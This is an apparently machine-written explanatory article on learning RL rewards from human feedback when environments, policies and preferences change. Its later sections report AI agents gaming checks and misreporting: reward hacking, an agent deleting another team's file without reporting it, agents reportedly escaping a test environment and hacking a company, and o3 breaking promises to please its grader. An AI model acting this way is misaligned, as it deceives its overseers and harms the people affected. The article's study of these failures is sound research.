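# Specifying an AI agent's reward from human feedback when the environment changes

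## Rewards, human feedback and what can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring rule comes from people's judgements of what the program did. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses an objective set in advance, whereas in RLHF, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people define the objective and keep refining it while the program learns.

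Human judgements collected in March can be a poor guide to an agent's reward by June. This can happen for several different reasons, and the right fix depends on which reason applies.

### The loop and its parts

The agent is the program being trained, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state (the situation, so far as it matters for what to do next), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The action also affects the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each available action, and training adjusts the network so that actions leading to high total reward become more probable. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward at each step.

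Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is roughly random and the temperature fluctuates. Over many attempts, turning the heater on in a cold room yields more reward than turning it off, so the policy settles near "on below 70, off above". The agent can influence the temperature but not the physical laws that determine how fast the room warms.

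In symbols, if a run of behaviour $\tau$ passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ with actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$ over $H$ steps, its total reward, or return, is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return. The value of a state, written $V_\pi(s)$, is the return to expect when starting from that state and following $\pi$ from then on.

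Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the mistake matters when the environment changes. If the thermostat's room starts at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step, the room reaches 68°F on the third step, and the total undiscounted reward over ten steps is 8. If an open window cuts the heating to half a degree per step, the room reaches 68°F on the sixth step and the total is 5. What people want from the room hasn't changed, so the reward function is still correct, but the value of being at 65°F has dropped from 8 to 5. A change like this can make every value the agent has stored wrong.

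### True reward, proxy reward and a delivery robot

According to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a person usually gives an agent a task by designing a stationary reward function, which is a single rule written once. This works for a thermostat, but people cannot write down the rule they would need for most jobs they care about.

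The true reward is the reward function that would express what the people concerned want. Nobody observes it directly, so the agent trains on a proxy reward instead. A proxy fitted to human feedback is called a reward model, and is usually a neural network. The feedback often consists of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the fitting adjusts the model until the preferred behaviour tends to score higher. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes the best policy under the fitted function is also the best under the true one. The assumption is often close enough to true. But if the agent trains hard against the proxy for long enough, the true reward can stop rising or fall while the proxy's score still climbs, a problem called over-optimisation.

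An invented example makes the terms concrete. A hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, and it can go two ways:

- Route A takes 6 minutes and involves no close passes with people.
- Route B takes 4 minutes and involves one close pass.

Suppose the true reward for a delivery is minus the number of minutes, minus 5 for every close pass. Route A then scores −6 and Route B scores −4 − 5 = −9, so A is better by 3 points. A proxy that counts only minutes scores A at −6 and B at −4, and an agent trained on it will take B every time. If the penalty for a close pass were less than 2 points, B would be the better route.

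In the example, unlike in a real hospital, we can see the true reward. Researchers design experiments where they can see it too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on video games without showing them the score, then used the score to check how well the learned reward had done. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version common in language-model research, where a large reward model stands in for the people and a smaller one is trained to imitate it. Such tests give exact measurements, but they leave out half of what can go wrong because they assume that "the people" have one fixed reward function.

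### Four kinds of change

**Environment change** is a change in what the environment contains or in how it responds to actions. Suppose the robot trained at night, when the corridors on route B are empty. Route B then has no close passes and a true reward of −4, so the minutes-only proxy correctly ranks it highest. In the morning the corridors fill up, and B's true reward falls to −9. Neither the true reward function nor the proxy has changed. The proxy always had the mistake of ignoring close passes, but no night-time delivery could expose it.

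**Policy shift** can happen even when the building stays the same. As the agent learns, its behavior changes and leads it into situations it hasn't met before. For example, the robot might start cutting through a waiting room, a route that appears in none of the clips people judged. The reward model will still score that route, but the score will be unreliable.

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in Pong, the table-tennis video game. Their method normally collects comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The agent's play had changed while Pong's scoring stayed the same, and the reward model, fitted to early play, had captured only part of that scoring.

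Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more data early on would not, in general, prevent this. They consider a language model whose reward model was trained on the starting policy's outputs. That reward model is typically the best available fit only for the first training update. Once the policy has changed, other parameter values for the same network would better predict people's choices on the new outputs, and even unlimited data from the starting policy would not close the gap. This happens because the network cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting makes it accurate where there is data and allows errors elsewhere. The argument depends on that imperfection, which is safe to assume.

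Environment change and policy shift can also occur together, and there is some useful mathematics for separating them. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, hold the true reward fixed and ask how far a policy's expected score under the reward model, $J^{\hat r}$, can lie from its expected score under the true reward, $J^{*}$. Their bound is

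$$|J^{\hat r} - J^{*}| \le C \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and $C$ measures how far the cases that now occur have moved away from that data. If nothing has moved, $C$ equals 1. Otherwise it is larger, and it multiplies whatever error was there to begin with. $C$ is itself at most the product of two factors. One depends only on the prompts, the requests that users send to a language model, which here take the place of the robot's surroundings. The other depends only on how far the policy has departed from the one that produced the training data.

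Suppose, for example, that crowded corridors made up a tenth of the cases people judged and now make up half. The factor for surroundings is then $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.1 + 0.5^2/0.9}$, or about 1.67. If the policy factor is 3, the product is 5, and a typical error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 could grow to at most 0.2, though the actual error may be lower. This bound does not hold if the agent now meets cases that had no chance of appearing in the training data. $L_{\text{train}}$ is also hard to measure in practice because the true reward cannot be observed directly. Separating the two factors is still useful because, as Tang and colleagues note, they have different causes and remedies.

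**Preference drift** is a change over time in what people want or in how they judge. Suppose that over a year the hospital's staff get used to robots by seeing them in shops and stations, and the penalty for a close pass falls from 5 points to 1. Route B now scores −5, which beats route A's −6. A reward model fitted in the first month was accurate then and was based on sincere answers, but it now picks the wrong route.

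*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt shifts in conditions as reasons that values change, and uses the term "stationarity assumption" for treating one set of values as a fixed target. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) identifies the same habit in how researchers collect data. Many studies question people in a single session, but researchers need to measure preferences repeatedly over time to find out whether they change. Even then, someone who gives a different answer later may have changed their mind or may just be inconsistent.

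Drift can also happen faster than from one generation to the next. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train agents by pressing keys for approval and disapproval. They conjectured, but had not tested experimentally, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so the same move earns less approval. If they are right, the meaning of a key press may change even while the trainer's wishes stay the same.

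**Influence on preferences** occurs when the agent's own actions change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In the earlier example, the penalty for a close pass fell from 5 to 1. That drop could also happen because the robot has brushed past the staff so often that they have stopped minding. Each early trip by route B scores 3 points less than route A, and each later trip scores 1 point more. If every trip is scored by how the staff feel on the day, wearing them down gives the higher total over a long enough run. Maximising the total therefore favours wearing the staff down, even if no designer intended it.

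*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the situation formally. A standard Markov decision process has states, actions, a transition rule and a single reward function. The paper's model adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and its transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ lets an action change the person as well as the surroundings. The same event can then earn different rewards under different values of $\theta$, and somebody has to decide which $\theta$ counts. In one example, Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, so the assistant can follow one instruction only by overriding the other.

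*Constructive Alignment* (2026), however, treats influence as neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that seems right for the robot. If it were always careful, close passes would also come to bother the staff less, and hardly anyone would object. The numbers would be the same as if it had worn them down.

After an environment change or a policy shift, people's old answers are still true but cover too few of the situations the agent now faces, so the natural repair is to collect more answers about those situations. After people's preferences drift, some old answers misstate what they want today, and pooling them with new ones can produce a compromise that matches nobody's preferences. After the agent influences people, new answers are doubtful too, because its behaviour helped to produce them. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. In the first three, the reward model's scores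 may stay high while complaints increase, whereas influence may make complaints disappear.

### From key presses to language models

People were training agents with human feedback well before the term RLHF existed. In 2009 Knox and Stone presented TAMER, a system that nine people used to teach agents to play Tetris with no coded reward function. By the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines, while the other methods compared cleared 5 or almost none, though some of those cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. TAMER assumed that a trainer's approval already accounted for long-term consequences, so the agent chose the action with the highest predicted approval. In that respect the signal was closer to a value than to a reward. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues moved to deep neural networks and asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Their agents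 needed human answers on less than 1% of their interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper acknowledges that the training target was the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers. ChatGPT used nearly the same method and made it famous. By 2026, in Lambert's account, RLHF had become one of several stages of language-model training, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

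## Deciding whether the reward can be written by hand

A one-line reward, the negative of each trip's duration in minutes, is enough for the hospital's delivery robot as long as the corridor on route B stays empty. If a ward moves into that corridor, the robot passes close to people on every trip by route B, and route A becomes the better choice. The written reward is still higher for route B, so the robot keeps driving through the ward.

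An engineer could fix this by adding a second term, minus 5 for each close pass. But someone first has to notice the problem, choose a penalty, and install a sensor that can detect close passes. The longer rule will also miss any new problem created by the building's next change. So the case for writing a reward by hand depends on how often such gaps appear, how much harm the agent does before someone fixes them, and whether anyone can write the missing term.

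### A boat that never finished the race

A written reward can also be wrong from the start, even in an environment that never changes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

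The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus paid along the way to make a task easier to learn. Some shaping rewards are harmless. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score for how promising a state is, such as the fraction of the course behind the boat, and pay a bonus of

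$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that goes round in a circle gives back on the second half of the loop whatever it gained on the first, so circling earns nothing. Bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The targets in CoastRunners didn't have this form, because they paid again on every lap.

Applying a known mathematical result would have prevented this failure, as long as the designers had a correct reward for finishing and added the bonus to it. OpenAI also suggested that a small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the circling, though its post reports no test of this. The suggestion is plausible because anyone who watched a single episode would have seen the problem, but most omissions are harder to spot.

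### Attributes that compete for the same resources

If a reward leaves something out, the agent will often reduce it rather than just ignore it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows why, using a model in which the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes. The person's utility $U$, which serves as the true reward, rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ prevents the person from having everything at once. The robot's proxy includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible. It reduces the other attributes only because they use resources that could go to the ones in the proxy.

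Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, with equal weight on each, and the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which takes more work and money. It leaves out diversity, which is about as costly to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is the hardest of the four. With invented starting values, and zero as the lowest possible value, optimisation could go like this:

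| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it began. A quantity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity explains the reversal. The sensitivity of an attribute is $\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$, or roughly the utility gained by putting one more unit of resource into that attribute. In the example it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 1/6 for ad revenue and 1/12 for well-being, so shifting resources to ad revenue raises true utility. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal and every further shift lowers true utility, but nothing in the proxy makes the robot stop there.

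Their main theorem covers any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute. Optimising it eventually drives true utility below any level one cares to name, if two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some further assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$.
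- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table nothing can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

The second condition is the useful one in practice. A robot that can only choose between two corridors loses at most 3 points per delivery under the minutes-only reward, because its choices can do only limited harm. If the same robot also controlled the lifts and fire doors, that reward would be much more dangerous.

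*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* has a related result that doesn't involve resources. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected score can never lower the expected true reward. When the agent can use any stochastic policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions), every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, except in the trivial case where one of the two is constant. When the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist, so restricting what the agent can do again makes an imperfect reward safer.

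### What updating the proxy buys

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals to replace the proxy, leave it alone or switch the robot off. This does not help by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue before the next review. The person's safest move is therefore to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

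Their positive result needs more assumptions. The robot must be efficient, lowering one attribute only to raise another, and it must move slowly compared with the time between reviews. At each review, the person must put the attributes with the highest current sensitivity into the proxy. Each step then improves true utility until the most sensitive attribute left out of the proxy is as sensitive as those in it. In the table, ad revenue and engagement quality were the right two attributes to name at the start, but keeping them after the middle row was a mistake. A person who reviewed often enough would have stopped at that row, which was the best state available.

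A robot that can hold every unmentioned attribute fixed does better still. With such a robot, the process converges to an optimum from any starting point if the person names the most and least sensitive attributes at each review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to avoid disturbing many attributes that nobody has listed.

These results support having people keep revising the reward. In the model, the person's utility function never changes and they already know which attributes matter most today, so the results don't show how a person would learn which attributes matter. Collecting comparisons is one way to learn this when the person can recognise a bad outcome but could not have listed it beforehand.

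### Defining the reward over a learned model

So far we have assumed that the clock measures the robot's time accurately. But many written rewards depend on a sensor whose readings the agent can manipulate. Suppose the hospital gives the robot a reward whenever a scanner on the ward registers a package. If the robot learns to wave an empty box at the scanner, it will collect the reward without delivering any medicine.

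*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts from an extreme version of this, a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which the agent may find a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own observations. With the box, the agent can show itself a reward of 1 forever, while without it the agent earns an average reward $r$ below 1. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the box exists, a plan to use it is worth at least $p$, and a plan to leave it alone is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$. With $r = 0.8$, using the box is the better plan once $p$ exceeds about 0.83. Exploring can raise $p$ as close to 1 as needed, so an agent that maximises observed reward ends up using the box to deceive itself.

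Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, choosing the program $q$ that best balances fit and simplicity:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where the prior $\rho(q)$ is higher for shorter programs. Utility then depends on the model's variables, including hidden ones, and not only on what the sensors show. If $z$ is a possible history of the hidden variables, then

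$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z).$$

Nobody knows in advance which variables the learned model will contain, so the designer writes a specification, such as "the medicine is on the ward". A matching algorithm then links the specification to whichever part of the model fits it.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment has three on/off variables that run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 for each correct guess at the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but its model predicts that it would then miss the deviations and guess worse, so it doesn't. Hibbard proves this for the example but offers no general theorem. The argument also depends on the environment staying a little unpredictable, because once an agent has an accurate model of a fully deterministic environment, observing it further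 adds nothing to utility.

This solves the problem of an agent fooling its own sensors, but it doesn't help when the utility function is missing a term. A robot with an excellent model of the building will still drive straight through the new ward if its utility is just the negative of the number of minutes it takes.

### When the model's variables disappear

The approach also introduces a new difficulty, because the variable that the reward refers to may change its meaning or drop out as the model improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Somebody then upgrades its model to quantum physics.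 Atoms are not basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it, so the old goal has no defined value and the agent can't plan until it gets a new one.

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If $U$ assigns utilities to the states of the old model $O_0$, he uses a map $\phi$ from the new model $O_1$ to $O_0$ and scores each new state by $U(\phi(\text{state}))$. The map may be probabilistic. He chooses $\phi$ together with a second map from $O_0$ to $O_1$, so that each model can replace the other as accurately as possible when predicting the effects of actions and the sensor readings. He measures the prediction errors with KL divergence.

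He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

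De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Its deeper limitation is that it uses only the structure of the two models and deliberately ignores what anyone calls the states. This worked in the corridor because the agent could see when it was at an end. But suppose the delivery robot's old map had one location called "ward" and its new map has six rooms, only one of which may store medicines. Comparing the two maps won't reveal which room the hospital meant. Someone has to ask the hospital, or the agent needs other evidence of what people want.

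A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the reward on raw sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal. The designer therefore has to weigh the risk of tampering against the risk that a reward tied to the model loses its meaning when the model improves.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

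Designers usually know which settings they had in mind when they wrote a reward, and the agent can use this information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for.

In their example, Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, but Rob comes across lava. Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, so an agent that takes it literally drives straight in. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested, so her choice of reward is not evidence that she thinks lava is fine.

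The formal version assumes that a designer tends to choose rewards that work well in the design setting $\tilde M$. The reward for a run of behaviour is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes taken or squares of grass crossed. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$. Then

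$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each candidate $w^*$:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

The normalising term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. Without it, the agent would favour any $w^*$ that scores all behaviour highly.

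In the delivery robot example, the engineer wrote "minus minutes" while every corridor was empty. No behaviour in that setting included a close pass, so the weight on close passes has no effect on the formula, and the robot's beliefs about that weight don't change. Suppose the robot initially considered penalties of 0, 1 and 5 points equally likely. When the ward moves in, route B scores −4, −5 or −9, depending on the penalty, and route A scores −6 in every case. Route B also averages −6, so a robot that compared averages would have no preference between the routes. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases and takes route A, even though nobody has edited the reward. If the true penalty were 1 point, this caution would lower the score by one point per trip.

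*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design (2023)* lists several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst-case reward, per state or over a whole run, and comparing each state with some baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in a small grid world called Lavaland, where the literal agent crossed the lava while the cautious one went around it. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed during design disagreed about certain cells. The literal agent headed for those cells, whereas the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

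The method is hard to apply exactly because calculating $\tilde Z$ means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, either by sampling or by acting as if the robot had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations. The method also assumes that the written reward worked in the setting it was designed for. Alice's reward met that condition, but the boat's score failed in the game it came from, so an agent using this method would take the circling as evidence that OpenAI wanted the boat to circle.

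### Where a program can check the result

Some writers conclude that people should stop trying to write down what they value. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that AI systems should learn them statistically. He imagines a chief executive who tells an AI system to maximise profits. A human employee would balance the instruction against norms such as not stealing, but the system would respect those norms only if they were part of its instructions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues, from biology, that no single utility function can capture an organism's ways of telling good from bad, because they evolved at different times and respond to different contexts.

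Those arguments concern everything people value, but many tasks require specifying far less. A program can test whether a sum is right or whether code produces the required output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* credits such automatic checking with changing the role of reinforcement learning in language models, and gives OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it stays correct however much the model's behaviour changes.

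A written check can also be harder to fool than a learned one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories (2026)* quotes DeepSeek's reasons for leaving neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training. DeepSeek's researchers had found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. They also gave up on scoring each step of the reasoning because they had trouble defining a step and judging whether it was correct. They did add a reward for sticking to one language, a rule that can be written by hand. It slightly lowered performance but made the answers easier to read, which is a reasonable trade.

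Language models can now write reward functions too. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes a loop in which a model proposes rewards as code, each valid candidate is used in a training run, and the results guide the next round of proposals. This saves people work, but it still requires a trustworthy test of the trained models, because the loop ranks candidates by how well those models do on reasoning problems.

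### How often agents exploit the checks

An agent can pass a test without doing the job, and agents often find ways to do this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

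| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The spread is wide, even between models from the same developer, so a check that is nearly safe with one agent can be almost useless with another. "Cheating" here covers more than fooling a scoring program. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The stated goal covered free space but not the other team's work, much like the unmentioned attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's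 model.

Other evidence suggests that low rates depend on the circumstances. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

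Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because Vaid's instructions came close to telling agents that only the tests mattered, though many real written rewards amount to the same instruction.

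### Learning the task or learning the grader

An agent that passes every check may have learned to do the task, or it may have learned to do whatever it believes the checker rewards. The two look identical as long as the check is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second disposition reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

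Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task, and choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

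Giving the grader and the leadership opposing preferences helps researchers tell whom the model is trying to please. They couldn't tell in early trials that described only one party's preference, because models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had had safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the models had an incentive to falsify reports.

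Reward hacking also seems to strengthen this disposition. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained versions of two other models on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues tested whether these models followed the grader's supposed preference on a neutral point of coding style. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 points before the hacking training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

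The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. Safety training might also change the result. Still, the result is a serious problem for the practice of patching a check whenever someone finds an exploit. A model that correctly predicts the patched check gets full reward, so training has nothing left to correct, and the model may behave differently as soon as it predicts that the check has changed. Replacing the written check with human feedback wouldn't necessarily help, because a reward model is also a grader.

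### Choosing

A reward usually combines parts written by hand with parts learned from people. The following tests help decide which method to use for each thing people want from the agent.

- Write the term by hand if a program can check the result itself. A test of whether a sum is right qualifies. A game score that usually goes with winning doesn't.
- Look at what the term leaves out and how much of it the agent could destroy. If the worst case is a few points per delivery, a written reward will do until someone improves it. If the agent can delete other people's work, collect human judgements of its behaviour from the start.
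- Compare the design setting with the place where the agent will work. A written reward is no guide to anything that never varied while its designer was testing it. The agent should avoid such things or ask about them.
- Rely on updates only if people review the agent's behaviour before it can do serious damage. For an agent that acts thousands of times an hour, a monthly review is too slow.
- Before deployment, train an agent hard against the reward and watch its highest-scoring runs. Keep at least one check out of training altogether, so that a score the agent has learned to produce isn't the only evidence that it works.

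Human feedback should not be the default where a reliable test exists, because replacing the test with a reward model adds errors without any benefit. Learned rewards can also fail in new environments, and agents that train on live users' reactions also find exploits.

The delivery robot needs both a hand-written term and human feedback. A clock can measure minutes, so the hospital can keep that term and write the whole reward as $-\text{minutes} - c \times \text{close passes}$. The choice of route depends on $c$, the penalty for each close pass, which no instrument measures and only the people in the corridor can supply.

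## Collecting feedback and fitting a reward to it

Few of the hospital's staff would know how many minutes of delay are as bad as one close pass, but most could say which of two deliveries they liked better, push the robot away from a bed, or press its stop button. Each of these acts gives some information about $c$, the penalty for a close pass. To estimate $c$ from an act, the designer has to assume something about why the person did it.

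### What to ask for

The table compares five kinds of feedback, drawing mainly on the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Feedback | Cost to the person | What it tells | What the designer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | Watching one clip, and keeping the scale steady between clips | How good one piece of behaviour is | A 6 means the same thing every time and from everyone |
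| Comparisons | Watching two clips | Which one is better, but not by how much | A bigger gap in reward makes the better clip a more likely choice |
| Corrections | Watching the robot work and being able to steer it | A better version of what the robot was doing | The person changed what mattered and left the rest alone on purpose |
| Demonstrations | Doing the whole task well | One good run out of all possible runs | The person came close to the best run, and wants the robot to act as a person would |
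| Signals from ordinary use, such as stops or facial expressions | Nothing extra | Hints, in large numbers | Why the person reacted, and what else they could have done |

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Scores seem more informative, since they show how much better one clip is than another. The researchers also tested perfectly consistent scores by fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip. On simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

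A single comparison provides little information, though, so a reward model can attribute a preference to the wrong cause. If all the clips of route A came from the day shift and all the clips of route B from the night shift, the model could learn from a preference for A to reward daylight. It is also hard to compare two deliveries that started from different places.

A demonstration gives the designer far more information, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often act differently from how they would want a machine to act. For example, a nurse carrying medicine down route B may brush past colleagues without bothering anyone, but that isn't evidence that a robot should do the same.

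Ordinary use is easy to record, but its meaning is uncertain, and even silence is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told trainers in advance how the agent would interpret their silence, as approval in one case and disapproval in the other. The trainers used silence accordingly, and the agent had to interpret it the same way to do well.

### What a key press means

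Researchers have read live praise and blame, where a trainer presses a key while the agent acts, in three incompatible ways:

- A press is a reward, and the agent should look for the behaviour that collects the highest total.
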